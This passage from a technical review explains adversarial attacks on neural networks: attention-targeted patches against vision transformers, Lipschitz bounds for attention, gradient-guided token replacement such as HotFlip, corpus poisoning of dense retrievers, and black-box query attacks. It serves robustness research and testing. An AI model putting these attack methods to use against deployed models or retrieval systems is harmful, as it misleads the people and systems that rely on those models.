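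Lovisotto and colleagues therefore compute part of the loss from the attention scores before softmax. Their attack, Attention-Fool, raises one chosen key's average score across all queries, or only its score for the class token's query. The derivative of a score doesn't contain the attention weight, so it stays large when the softmax is saturated.

In the toy example, adding 0.02 times the second score to the objective is enough to make the attack raise u. Using the second attention weight instead would require a multiplier above 1.08. If the first score were 10 instead of 4, the required multipliers would be 0.04 for the score and 825 for the weight.

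The attack combines heads and layers by taking the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which gives more weight to the heads where the attack is already succeeding. A plain average might reward small changes in every head without capturing attention in any. The attack also rescales queries and keys to an average length of 1 so that heads with naturally large scores don't dominate.

The main experiment used adversarial patches. A patch attack can change a few neighbouring pixels by any amount but no others, so the perturbation is small in area but easy to see. The patch covered 16 by 16 pixels in the top left corner, which is exactly one token, and PGD optimised it for 250 steps on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives robust accuracy, with the attention loss aimed at the class token's query. "384" marks models that take images 384 pixels square, where the patch covers 0.17% of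 the image instead of 0.5%.

| Model | No attack | Cross-entropy | With attention loss | Cross-entropy, momentum | With attention loss, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 13.5% | 2.6% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B-384 | 86.4% | 31.2% | 13.0% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 36.0% | 33.7% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B-384 | 82.0% | 58.8% | 57.2% | 41.7% | 40.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 55.1% | – | 49.0% | – |

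On the two ViT models, the attention loss found many adversarial patches that cross-entropy had missed. But adding momentum to the ordinary attack helped almost as much on those models, and far more than the attention loss did on the DeiT models. The weak score route therefore only partly explains why the ordinary attack failed, and a tester should improve the search before attributing a failure to the loss.

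The attention loss made a larger difference on DETR, an object detector that passes the output of a convolutional network to a transformer. The attacker used a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, less than 0.64% of the picture, to try to make the detector miss objects anywhere in it. The scores below are for 100 photographs and give the mean average precision, a standard measure of detection quality from 0 to 100. They exclude objects and detections that lie mostly under the patch.

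| Convolutional part of DETR | No attack | Cross-entropy | With attention loss | Attention loss alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.00 | 34.91 | 21.03 | 29.52 |
| ResNet-50, double resolution | 54.25 | 17.67 | 7.34 | 15.03 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.41 | 31.76 | 2.07 | 2.05 |
| ResNet-101, double resolution | 56.74 | 34.71 | 4.19 | 10.18 |

The attack in the last column only drew attention to one token in the first transformer layer, without using the detector's output. It still did more damage than cross-entropy on all four models. With a patch of 48 by 48 pixels, however, it was no better than cross-entropy on the two ResNet-50 versions.

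### Patch-Fool and the loss after softmax

*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar attack, developed at about the same time. The attack first picks the patch that receives the most attention in the fifth layer of the clean network. It then maximises cross-entropy plus a small multiple of the attention weights that the patch receives, summed over queries, heads and layers. These weights are softmax outputs, so their derivatives shrink as the softmax saturates.

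Fu and colleagues also found that the two parts of the loss can push the patch in opposite directions. When the attention gradient has a negative dot product with the cross-entropy gradient, Patch-Fool keeps only the part of the attention gradient that is perpendicular to the cross-entropy gradient. With one patch, DeiT-B's robust accuracy was 22.12% under cross-entropy alone, 63.46% under the plain sum of the two losses, and 18.95% under the corrected sum.

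Lovisotto and colleagues tested the Patch-Fool loss with their own optimiser and a fixed patch position. DeiT-B kept a robust accuracy of 52.9%, compared with 16.8% under cross-entropy with momentum. They took this as confirmation that the gradient of a loss computed after softmax is too small. But if their version kept the cross-entropy term, as the original does, adding a tiny gradient should have barely changed the attack's strength, so conflicting gradients probably explain much of the result. The argument for using pre-softmax scores is sound, but this comparison is poor evidence for it.

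Patch-Fool's most useful result concerns perturbation strength. Fu and colleagues limited how much each pixel in a single patch could change and compared DeiT-S with ResNet-50, a convolutional network of similar size, on 2,500 ImageNet photographs.

| Largest change to a pixel in the patch | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 66.83% | 51.16% |
| 32/255 | 45.83% | 35.18% |
| 128/255 | 14.50% | 24.64% |
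| No limit | 6.25% | 24.00% |

The transformer is more robust than ResNet-50 to weak patches but less robust to strong ones. Concentrating the changes in one patch also favors ResNet-50. When the attack could alter 0.5% of the image's pixels, DeiT-S scored 7.89% and ResNet-50 24.00% if all the altered pixels lay in one patch. If they could lie anywhere, DeiT-S scored 3.57% and ResNet-50 0.16%.

A plausible explanation is that a weak or scattered change doesn't raise any one key's score enough to redirect attention, while a strong change to one token can. Fu and colleagues' attention maps fit this explanation: ordinary PGD with a budget of 0.003 left them nearly unchanged, while Patch-Fool visibly altered them. Their claim that transformers are consistently weaker against unlimited patches is less well supported for larger models. With cross-entropy alone, DeiT-B scored 22.12% and ResNet-152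 22.64%.

### How steep attention can become

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio of output change to input change. If an attention layer had a small Lipschitz constant, no perturbation within the budget could change its output much.

Standard attention has no such constant over all possible inputs. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved this by looking at a token whose entries are all zero. Its scores are zero whatever the other tokens are, so it attends to all of them equally. In the simplest case, each token is one number, the score of tokens i and j is a·xᵢ·xⱼ, and each value is the token itself. With n tokens, the slope of the zero token's output in its own input is then

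1/n + a × (the variance of the n tokens)

The variance has no upper limit, and neither does the slope. With a = 1 and tokens 0, 10 and −10, the slope is 67, and with tokens 0, 100 and −100 it is 6,667. In the second case, the slope predicts that moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 will raise its output by 667. The output actually rises by just under 100, because it is a weighted average of the tokens and can't exceed the largest one. A slope can therefore overestimate the effect of a finite change as badly as it can underestimate it.

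Kim and colleagues proposed an alternative to standard attention that bases each score on the distance between a query and a key instead of their dot product. If queries and keys share the same matrix, this version has a finite Lipschitz constant for any fixed number of tokens. They also note that standard attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs stay within a bounded region, and in most transformers a normalisation step before each attention layer keeps them there.

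Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, worked out how large the constant is on a bounded region. If every token has length at most R, it is no more than

√3·‖V‖·√(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n)

where ‖V‖ and ‖A‖ are the largest singular values of the value matrix and of the scaled product of the key and query matrices. For fixed R, the bound grows in proportion to √n. They constructed inputs that reach this growth rate, so no better rate is possible for realistic numbers of tokens. On passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles, the local slopes in the language model BERT grew more slowly, roughly as the fourth root of n.

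The √n growth can come from the value route alone. Suppose all 196 tokens of an image attend only to the first one, and values equal the tokens themselves. Changing the first token by a vector of length 1 changes all 196 outputs by the same vector, so the total Euclidean change is √196 = 14. Likewise, once a patch has made the other tokens attend to it through the score route, the value route copies its content to every output.

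Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derived a bound that keeps the two routes apart. For one head, the largest singular value of the derivative is at most

‖V‖·(‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖·M)

P is the matrix of attention weights, X is the matrix of tokens, and M is the largest singular value of the softmax Jacobian over all queries. The first term comes from the value route and the second from the score route. M is at most 1/2, which it reaches when a query splits its attention equally between two keys. Some earlier work used 1 for this limit, but the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) also gives 1/2 as the exact value. M falls to 0.035 for weights of 0.982 and 0.018, and to 1/196, or 0.005, when a query attends equally to 196 keys.

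An earlier bound by Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SpecFormer*, does not depend on the attention weights and contains the factor n(n + 1), which is 38,612 for 196 tokens. Yudin and colleagues measured their bound on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and found it much tighter than previous ones. Hu and colleagues cite an analysis in which the derivative of attention is largest when all the weight falls on one key, while Yudin and colleagues say that concentration makes attention more stable. Their bound helps reconcile these claims, because concentration shrinks the score route's term but increases the value route's term if many queries concentrate on the same key.

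### Small slopes and large responses

These bounds describe the slope at one input, or the steepest slope in a region. In the two-key example, the slope with respect to the second score starts at 0.018, rises to 0.25 when the scores are equal, and then falls again. A bound computed at the starting point holds only for changes too small to reach the steeper region.

The table shows how little the starting slope reveals. In each row, one key's score rises by 8 and the others stay the same.

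| Scores at the start | Slope of the key's weight | Predicted rise | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 4, and 0 for the rising key | 0.018 | 0.14 | 0.96 |
| 8, and 0 for the rising key | 0.0003 | 0.003 | 0.50 |
| 12, and 0 for the rising key | 0.000006 | 0.00005 | 0.018 |
| 196 equal scores | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.93 |

Concentrated attention is robust in the fourth row because the attacker can't close the gap of 12. In the second row the attacker can close the gap, although the small slope makes the attention look robust. The results of Castin and colleagues for very long tokens are consistent with this. In that limit, the score route's slope vanishes for nearly every input, but the exceptions include ties between the best-matching keys. A finite perturbation can carry the scores across a tie, and the output then jumps. A tester should therefore judge a head by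 comparing the gap between its scores with the largest change in score that an attack can produce.

This matters for JaSMin, the training penalty that Yudin and colleagues built from their bound. Let p₍₁₎ and p₍₂₎ be a query's two largest attention weights. The penalty uses

p₍₁₎·(1 − p₍₁₎ + p₍₂₎)

which is never smaller than the largest singular value of the softmax Jacobian. One version takes the logarithm of this quantity for the worst query in each head and adds up the results. Keeping the quantity below 0.1, for example, forces the largest weight to be either below 0.113 or above 0.887, so training pushes attention towards one extreme or the other. A second version favours even weights over at least the top k keys. Yudin and colleagues compared both with the SpecFormer penalty, which limits the largest singular values of the query, key and value matrices. The table shows ViT-B on CIFAR-100,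 a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Training penalty | No attack | PGD, 4 steps, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.05% | 13.11% | 2.10% |
| SpecFormer | 90.06% | 12.61% | 3.05% |
| JaSMin, either extreme | 88.83% | 18.90% | 3.62% |
| JaSMin, even weights (k = 10) | 91.08% | 15.47% | 2.45% |

JaSMin's gain is almost six points under PGD but a point and a half under AutoAttack. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the gain under AutoAttack was larger, with accuracy rising from 6.86% to as much as 11.95%. The penalty reduced the slope of the whole network, as intended. But both of the patterns it encourages can combine a small slope with a large response, and four steps of PGD are a weak test of a model with small slopes. An attack on the scores before softmax would show how much of the improvement is real.

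### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

Early studies often reported that vision transformers resist adversarial examples better than convolutional networks, and suggested that this was because transformers attend to the whole image. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) argues that many of these comparisons were unfair because they set large, extensively pretrained transformers against smaller convolutional networks. It reports that the accuracy of both kinds of network falls almost to zero under strong attacks with PGD or Carlini and Wagner's method.

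The best-controlled comparison of transformers and convolutional networks under ordinary training is a 2021 study by Bai and colleagues. According to *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), the difference in adversarial robustness disappeared when they matched DeiT-S with a ResNet-50 of similar capacity and used the same optimiser and data augmentation for both. The transformer still did better on corrupted and unusual photographs, which Bai and colleagues attributed to attention itself. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier experiments that transformers are not inherently more robust, though it also cites a 2024 regularisation method that made them more robust than convolutional networks.

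Small gradients could still have made transformers look more robust than they are in such tests. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) checked for misleading gradients in the attention layers using an attack that replaces problematic operations with smoother approximations during the backward pass. This check suits operations without a useful derivative, but attention has an exact derivative that is just small, so a loss on the scores tests for the problem more directly.

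The training method can matter as much as the architecture. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) attacked networks trained on unlabelled images with two methods, DINO and MoCo v3. Under one of the paper's stronger PGD settings, the ViT-B transformer trained with DINO kept 8.58% accuracy and the ResNet kept 0.18%. With MoCo v3, the figures were 1.14% and 1.06%. The transformer's advantage almost disappears with MoCo v3, so a test of only the DINO networks would have wrongly attributed it to the architecture alone.

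Adversarial training gives mixed results too. In *EasyRobust* (2025), the transformer ViT-S/16 beat a ResNet-50 of similar size by 4.30 percentage points under AutoAttack at 4/255, and by 1.33 points on unperturbed images. By contrast, convolutional networks did better in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), which ranked pretrained networks after a short period of adversarial training on new tasks. The convolutional networks ConvNeXt-T and ResNet-50, both already made robust during pretraining on ImageNet, took the first four places, each with two different training losses. A DeiT-S with the same kind of pretraining came 22nd, and a ViT-S with ordinary pretraining came 18th. Among larger robustly pretrained networks, a ConvNeXt-B reached the top ten, while a ViT-B with the same training loss came 23rd.

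The 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models on the public leaderboard RobustBench in February 2025 included both the convolutional ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists ConvNeXt-L at 78.8% accuracy on unperturbed ImageNet photographs and 60.1% under AutoAttack at 4/255. According to the same paper, its four main models had different training recipes, including a shorter schedule for ResNet-101, so their scores can't isolate the effect of attention.

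The evidence doesn't support a general ranking of the two architectures, but they do respond differently to particular kinds of perturbation. A strong patch in one corner hurts ordinary transformers more than ordinary ResNets, while weak changes scattered over the image hurt the ResNets more. *In Transformer We Trust?* reports that transformers are especially sensitive to changes in phase, the part of an image's frequency description that determines where its wave patterns line up. It also finds that adversarial examples made for one architecture seldom fool the other, so a tester who computes perturbations on a convolutional network and tries them on a transformer will overestimate the transformer's robustness.

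## Text inputs, where small steps do not exist

An attack on an image can change every pixel by a tiny amount. Text doesn't allow this, because no word lies a hundredth of the way from "good" to "decent". Gradients can still guide a search for adversarial text, but every change replaces one word or character with another, and the gradient only estimates the effect of that replacement.

### Tokens, one-hot vectors and embeddings

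A language model's tokens may be words, parts of words or single characters, all from a fixed vocabulary. Like a class label, each token has a one-hot vector, with a single 1 in the token's position. Multiplying this vector by the model's embedding matrix, which has one row per token, selects the token's row, called its embedding. The rest of the network works only with embeddings.

Embeddings are ordinary numbers, so backpropagation can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to them. The problem comes when an attacker takes a step along that gradient. A toy sentiment classifier, for example, has embeddings of two numbers each. It adds up the embeddings of the words in a review to get a pair (u, v), and gives the positive class the logit u + v² and the negative class the logit 0. In the review "A good film", "good" has the embedding (0.5, 0.5), and the other embeddings add up to zero.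 The positive class, which is correct, has the logit 0.75 and the probability 0.68, so the loss is 0.39.

The gradient with respect to the embedding of "good" is (−0.32, −0.32). A signed step of 0.1 moves the embedding to (0.4, 0.4) and raises the loss to 0.45, but no word has that embedding. The nearest word is still "good", so rounding to a real word undoes the step.

Partial derivatives can estimate the effect of replacing a whole word. Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2021) are therefore too pessimistic when they conclude, in *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers*, that these derivatives are useless for tokens because a token can't change slightly.

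### Scoring every replacement at once

Let eₐ be the embedding of the current token, e_b the embedding of a candidate, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. The replacement changes the embedding by e_b − eₐ, so the first-order approximation gives

change in loss ≈ (e_b − eₐ)·g

Differentiating the loss with respect to the one-hot vector gives the same estimate. If the vector's entries could take any value, the input embedding would be the sum of all token embeddings, each multiplied by its entry, and the derivative of the loss with respect to token w's entry would be e_w·g. Replacing token a with token b lowers a's entry from 1 to 0 and raises b's from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss is e_b·g − eₐ·g. Tokens that don't appear in the text have entries of zero, but their derivatives are generally nonzero, so the gradient can be used to score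 them too.

In the toy classifier, suppose the candidates to replace "good" are "solid", "decent" and "fine".

| Word | Embedding | One-hot derivative | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.32 | – |
| solid | (0.2, 0.4) | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| decent | (−0.3, 0.2) | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| fine | (−0.9, −1.2) | 0.67 | 0.99 |

By this estimate, "fine" is the best replacement for the attacker.

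One backward pass produces the gradient g for every position in the text, and multiplying each g by the embedding matrix scores every token in the vocabulary as a replacement at that position. A text of 30 tokens with a vocabulary of 32,500 has about 975,000 possible single replacements, and computing their exact losses would take a forward pass for each.

### HotFlip

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this estimate to attack a classifier that reads text one character at a time and sorts articles from AG News, a standard dataset, into four topics. The basic operation, a flip, replaces one character with another. HotFlip treats an insertion or a deletion as a series of flips, because the later characters in the word shift by one place. It then divides the estimate by the Euclidean length of the combined change, so that operations with many flips don't get high scores just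 for being larger.

HotFlip uses beam search to combine several changes. It keeps the ten most promising altered texts, computes a new gradient for each, and extends each by one more change. The perturbation budget limits the number of changed characters, here to 10% of the text. Ebrahimi and colleagues also ruled out any change that turned a word into another word in the vocabulary, since that could alter the meaning.

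Changing one character, from "mood" to "mooP", switched the classifier's answer from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%. On average, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters, and it produced wrong answers with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of articles. The changes affected people much less. In a test with 600 articles, half of them altered, participants' median accuracy was 87.49% on the originals and 85.71% on the altered ones.

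Ebrahimi and colleagues then trained new classifiers on altered text and attacked them with HotFlip, this time with flips only.

| Training | Error rate on ordinary text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With adversarial noise added to embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With HotFlip examples | 7.65% | 69.32% |

The noisy embeddings don't correspond to any characters, which may be why training on them helped less than training on real altered text. Even the best classifier failed on most articles. The training attack saved time by computing one gradient and making all its flips at once, which made it weaker than the beam search used in the test.

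HotFlip was much less effective on whole words. Changing "good" to "bad" in a film review also changes the correct label, so the attack could use only replacements with similar embeddings and the same part of speech. It also could not replace common function words. Under these rules, one or two replacements made a sentiment classifier mislabel only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

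Even beam search can miss changes that work only in combination. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) gives the example of a double negative, which a search may never find if it adds one change at a time. Keeping ten texts reduces this risk, but the first change must still score well enough on its own to stay among the ten.

Fursov and colleagues compared seven attacks, and HotFlip had the lowest or joint lowest score on all four datasets. They assumed a black-box attacker, who has to take gradients from a smaller substitute network, so the result may not apply to HotFlip with white-box access.

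### Long jumps on a curved loss

An image attack can shrink its steps until the first-order approximation is accurate. A replacement always covers the full distance between two embeddings, and the gradient can change along the way. In the toy classifier, the estimate gets worse as the distance grows:

| Replacement for "good" | Distance between embeddings | Estimated change in loss | Actual change | Predicted class |
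|---|---|---|---|---|
| solid | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.14 | Positive |
| decent | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.44 | Negative |
| fine | 2.20 | 0.99 | 0.07 | Positive |

The word the gradient ranks first, "fine", fails, while the word ranked second succeeds. At "good", lowering v lowers the positive logit. But once v is below zero, lowering it further raises v² and therefore the logit, and at "fine" v is far below zero.

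Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, measured how often the gradient identifies the best replacement token in an attack on a dense retriever. Such a retriever turns queries and passages into lists of numbers and returns the passages whose lists have the largest dot products with the query's. The attack changes a passage one token at a time until the retriever returns it for many unrelated queries. The replacement ranked highest by the gradient was the best one 9% of the time, and the best one was among the top ten 58% of the time. A random guess from the vocabulary of 32,500 tokens would be right about 0.003% of the time, so the gradient estimate is far better than chance but too unreliable to use alone.

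Attacks therefore use the gradient to shortlist candidates, then run the model on each one to find its actual loss. In the toy example, three forward passes are enough to reject "fine" and choose "decent". For one retriever, a random shortlist needed 900 tokens to match a HotFlip shortlist of 30.

The benefit of the gradient varies widely between models. The table shows how often a single altered passage appeared among the top 20 results for new queries, in a collection of 10,000 passages from the Natural Questions dataset. Every shortlist had 150 candidates.

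| Retriever | Random shortlist | HotFlip | HotFlip candidates from all positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 80.24% | 91.08% | 92.5% |
| ANCE | 31.0% | 65.68% | 80.92% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 1.66% | 2.03% | 2.19% |

The version of HotFlip in the third column picks one position at random and takes all 150 candidates from there. Su and colleagues instead took the five highest-scoring tokens at each of the passage's 30 positions. On Contriever, their shortlist contained the best candidate overall more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 13% for HotFlip's. A tester who gets a high robustness score from a HotFlip attack should check how the attack built its shortlist. As with any failed search, the low scores for DPR don't prove that the model is robust.

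### Blending words, then rounding back

Continuous relaxation allows small steps by letting the input stop being text during the search. Each position gets a list of adjustable scores, one for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the model receives the weighted average of all the embeddings:

blended embedding = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + p_V e_V

Gradient descent can change the scores by any amount. If one weight is 1 and the others are 0, the blend is the embedding of an ordinary token.

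*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) uses Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the scores and divides the result by a temperature before softmax. A lower temperature brings the blend closer to a single token but can make the gradient tiny, because the softmax saturates. Without noise, two tokens with scores of 1 and 0 have weights of 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1, and 0.99995 and 0.00005 at a temperature of 0.1, where the softmax is saturated. The starting scores involve the same trade-off. Guo and colleagues start the original token at 12 or 15 and all the others at 0. With a vocabulary of 30,000 and a temperature of 1, that gives the original token a weight of 84% or 99% before noise.

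The search minimises the margin, with two penalties. A language model penalises unnatural wording, and a similarity score penalises changes in meaning.

A blend of words may fool the model even when no real text near it does. In the toy classifier, an equal blend of "good" and "fine" has the embedding (−0.2, −0.35) and a positive-class logit of −0.08, so the classifier labels the review negative. With either word alone, it labels the review positive.

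Guo and colleagues deal with this gap by treating the final weights as probabilities. They sample up to 100 real texts and stop at the first one the model misclassifies. The attack reduced the language model BERT's accuracy on AG News from 95.1% to 2.5%. An earlier attack that used only the model's outputs had reduced it to 10.6%.

Rounding to tokens can also fail when the tokens are converted to text. A search might choose "jui" and "cy", which spell "juicy", but the model's tokeniser would split that word into "juic" and "y". Guo and colleagues found such mismatches in about 2% of tokens, and computed their accuracy figures after retokenising the text.

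More seriously, the attack may change the correct answer. In one example, the model has to decide whether a statement contradicts a passage about limits on pesticides. The attack changes "no assigned value" to "varying assigned value", and the model's answer changes from contradiction to agreement. The new statement no longer denies that limits exist, so the new answer is arguably correct. The similarity penalty evidently doesn't prevent every change in meaning, so some of the drop in accuracy may reflect such changes.

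Blends also arise without an attack, as in models that compute on encrypted data and can't produce an exact one-hot vector. For these models, *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025) reorders the vocabulary so that the blended tokens are at least related in meaning. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses blends only to compute derivatives at the original text, so it doesn't need to round them back to tokens.

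### Other uses of the replacement estimate

The derivatives that help an attacker choose a word can also show which words influenced a prediction. Madsen and colleagues describe one method that combines all the one-hot derivatives at a position into a single magnitude, such as their Euclidean length. This loses the sign, so it doesn't show whether a word supported the prediction or counted against it. The gradient can also be zero for a word that matters, for instance when a ReLU unit is off.

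Integrated gradients, another method in their survey, corrects for curvature by averaging the gradient along a straight line between the input and a neutral baseline. In the toy classifier, the gradient at "good" predicts that switching to "fine" will lower the positive logit by 3.1, but the average gradient along the line between the two words gives the true fall of 0.21. This helps an attacker little, because each candidate replacement would need its own line and several backward passes. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) uses no gradients and instead replaces a token with one of its nearest neighbours in embedding space, the closest available substitute for a small change.

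*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses the estimate to train language models. A reward model scores each step of a solution, and the method divides that score among the step's tokens according to how much the score would change if each were replaced with a neutral token. The trained model's average on seven mathematics benchmarks depended on the neutral token: 53.8% with the padding token, 51.4% with an all-zero embedding, and 50.3% with the marker that ends a reply. A model trained with every token receiving its step's score averaged 50.6%, so the end marker brought no benefit. Wu and colleagues suggest that the all-zero embedding makes the estimate less reliable because the reward model never saw such an input in training.

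*DataDignity* (2026) uses the same approximation to rank documents by their influence on a model's answer. It estimates the effect of moving the model's internal activations a small fraction of the way towards a document's representation. The researcher can make this fraction as small as they like, so the method avoids the long jumps that make the effects of word replacements hard to predict.

Researchers have also used related searches against the safety training of chat models.

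A defender can use the estimate too. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) tried to stop people from training a smaller "student" model on a larger model's written reasoning without permission. They altered the reasoning to make it poor training material but kept the final answers correct. One version used HotFlip's formula to find the replacements that would most increase a stand-in student's loss. It had little effect, which they attribute to the limit of 30 replacements per text. Another version took ten signed steps in embedding space and rounded each result to the nearest token, which changed more than 100 tokens per text on average in one set of experiments. Asking a language model to rewrite the reasoning worked better than either version, and lowered one student's accuracy on school mathematics problems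 from 74.9% to 13.6%.

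## Attacks that cannot read the gradient

Attacks on text use the gradient to shortlist replacements, then run the model on each one. A black-box attacker can only run the model, and each run, called a query, returns probabilities or just a label. Such an attack has a query budget as well as a perturbation budget. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) defines a score-based attack as an attempt to push the margin below zero within both budgets.

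### Measuring one derivative at a time

The simplest way to estimate a derivative is to change one input number slightly in each direction and compare the losses:

∂loss/∂xᵢ ≈ (loss with xᵢ + h − loss with xᵢ − h) / 2h

In the four-number classifier, the first input is 0.6. With h = 0.01, the loss is 0.50504 at 0.61 and 0.52109 at 0.59. Dividing the difference by 2h gives a derivative of −0.80, which matches the value from backpropagation. The error of this finite difference shrinks in proportion to h², but if h is too small, rounding hides the difference between the two losses.

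The method takes two queries per input number, so one gradient for a colour photograph 224 pixels square takes 301,056 queries. A hundred steps of PGD would need about 30 million. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) considered a network with larger images, where a full gradient takes 536,406 queries, and so estimated and updated only 128 input numbers at a time.

They also searched over small noise images, 32 pixels square, and enlarged them to full size before adding them to the photograph. A small noise image has 3,072 numbers, so estimating its full gradient takes 6,144 queries. This smaller search space may not contain an adversarial example, so the attack raises the resolution when progress stalls. Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue that rough estimates are good enough, since the fast gradient sign method uses only the signs of the gradient.

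### Averaging over random directions

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) changed all the input numbers at once. Their method, natural evolution strategies (NES), draws a random direction u, with entries from a bell curve of variance 1, measures the slope along u with two queries, and multiplies u by that slope. The average of these products over many directions estimates the gradient.

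Suppose u is (1, −1, 1, 1) in the four-number classifier. The slope along u is −1.61, so the estimate is (−1.61, 1.61, −1.61, −1.61), while the true gradient is (−0.80, 0.80, −0.40, 0.40). Three of the four signs are right. Averaging over many directions cancels the errors, and the estimate approaches the gradient.

When an estimate uses n directions and the number of inputs d is much larger, the cosine between the estimate and the gradient is typically about √(n/d). Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries, enough for 25 directions, for each estimate on a network with 268,203 inputs. The cosine is then about 0.01, and only about 50.3% of the estimate's signs match the gradient's.

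This tiny majority is still useful because a signed step moves every input number. To first order, the step raises the loss by about 1% as much as an exact signed step would. Using the same 50 queries for finite differences would give 25 exact derivatives, and moving only those 25 input numbers would raise the loss by about 0.01% as much as the exact step. The attack also uses momentum, which averages out some of the noise across steps.

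### What the probabilities give away

Both methods need a quantity to measure, and softmax probabilities supply several. Minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability is the cross-entropy loss itself. Probabilities also reveal the differences between logits. Each log-probability is a logit minus the logarithm of the same sum of exponentials, and this shared term cancels when we subtract one log-probability from another:

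ln pᵢ − ln pⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ

For example, probabilities of 0.659 and 0.242 have logarithms of −0.417 and −1.417, so their logits differ by 1.0. A black-box attacker who sees every probability therefore knows every logit, apart from a constant added to all of them. That constant does not change the cross-entropy, margin or ratio losses, so the attacker can compute them all.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues used the difference of log-probabilities as their loss and found the logarithm essential, because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability. With two classes, reducing the margin from 5 to 4.9 lowers the correct class's probability by only 0.0007 but lowers the difference of log-probabilities by 0.1.

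Rounding the output removes some of this information. The table shows what an attacker can work out about the margin of a two-class model.

| Output | True margin 1 | True margin 6 | True margin 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities in 32-bit arithmetic | 1.00 | 6.00 | 20.00 |
| Probabilities to four decimal places | 1.00 | 5.99 | Above 9.9 |
| Probabilities to two decimal places | 0.99 | Above 5.3 | Above 5.3 |
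| Label only | Above 0 | Above 0 | Above 0 |

At a margin of 20, the computed loss rounds to zero even in 32-bit arithmetic, but the margin is still visible in the wrong class's tiny probability.

Rounding also limits how small a finite-difference step can be. In the four-number classifier, changing the first input by 0.001 either way gives probabilities of 0.5992 and 0.5982. Both round to 0.60 at two decimal places, so the estimated derivative of the loss is zero. Changing the input by 0.1 either way gives 0.65 and 0.55 and an estimate of −0.84, close to the true −0.80. A larger step can therefore produce a change that is still detectable after rounding, but it estimates the derivative of a curved loss less accurately.

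A defender can add noise instead. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes multiplying the logits by a random factor. Suppose two queries have margins of 0.38 and 0.42, and the random factors are 1.3 and 1.1. The attacker sees 0.49 and 0.46 and concludes that the margin fell when it rose. The defence targets only score-based attacks. A positive factor never changes which logit is largest, so it would not affect an attack that uses only labels.

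### When the model returns less

Ilyas and colleagues also tested what happens when the model returns only the top class and its probability. In a targeted attack, this output does not include the target's probability unless the target ranks first. Their attack therefore starts from a photograph of the target class. It then alternates between raising the target's probability and shrinking the allowed distance from the image being attacked, while keeping the target ranked first.

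For a model that returns only labels, the attack used a substitute for the probability. It added random noise to 50 copies of a candidate image and measured how often the model still chose the target class. An image well inside the target's region keeps its label under noise more often than one near the edge, so this score changes gradually even though the label itself changes abruptly.

On an ImageNet network with a max-norm budget of 0.05, the median targeted attack took 11,550 queries when the attacker could see all the class probabilities, 49,624 when it could see only the top one, and 2.7 million when it could see only the label. The label-only attack took 54 times as many queries as the top-probability attack almost entirely because it uses 50 noisy copies of the image to estimate each score.

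### Random search with squares

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) does not estimate a gradient. The max-norm version first adds vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving each colour channel in a stripe up or down by the full ε. At each later query, it picks a square at a random position and sets the perturbation there to ε or −ε, with one sign for each colour channel. It keeps the change if the margin falls and undoes it otherwise. On a 224×224 image, the squares shrink from 50 pixels wide to 3 over 10,000 queries.

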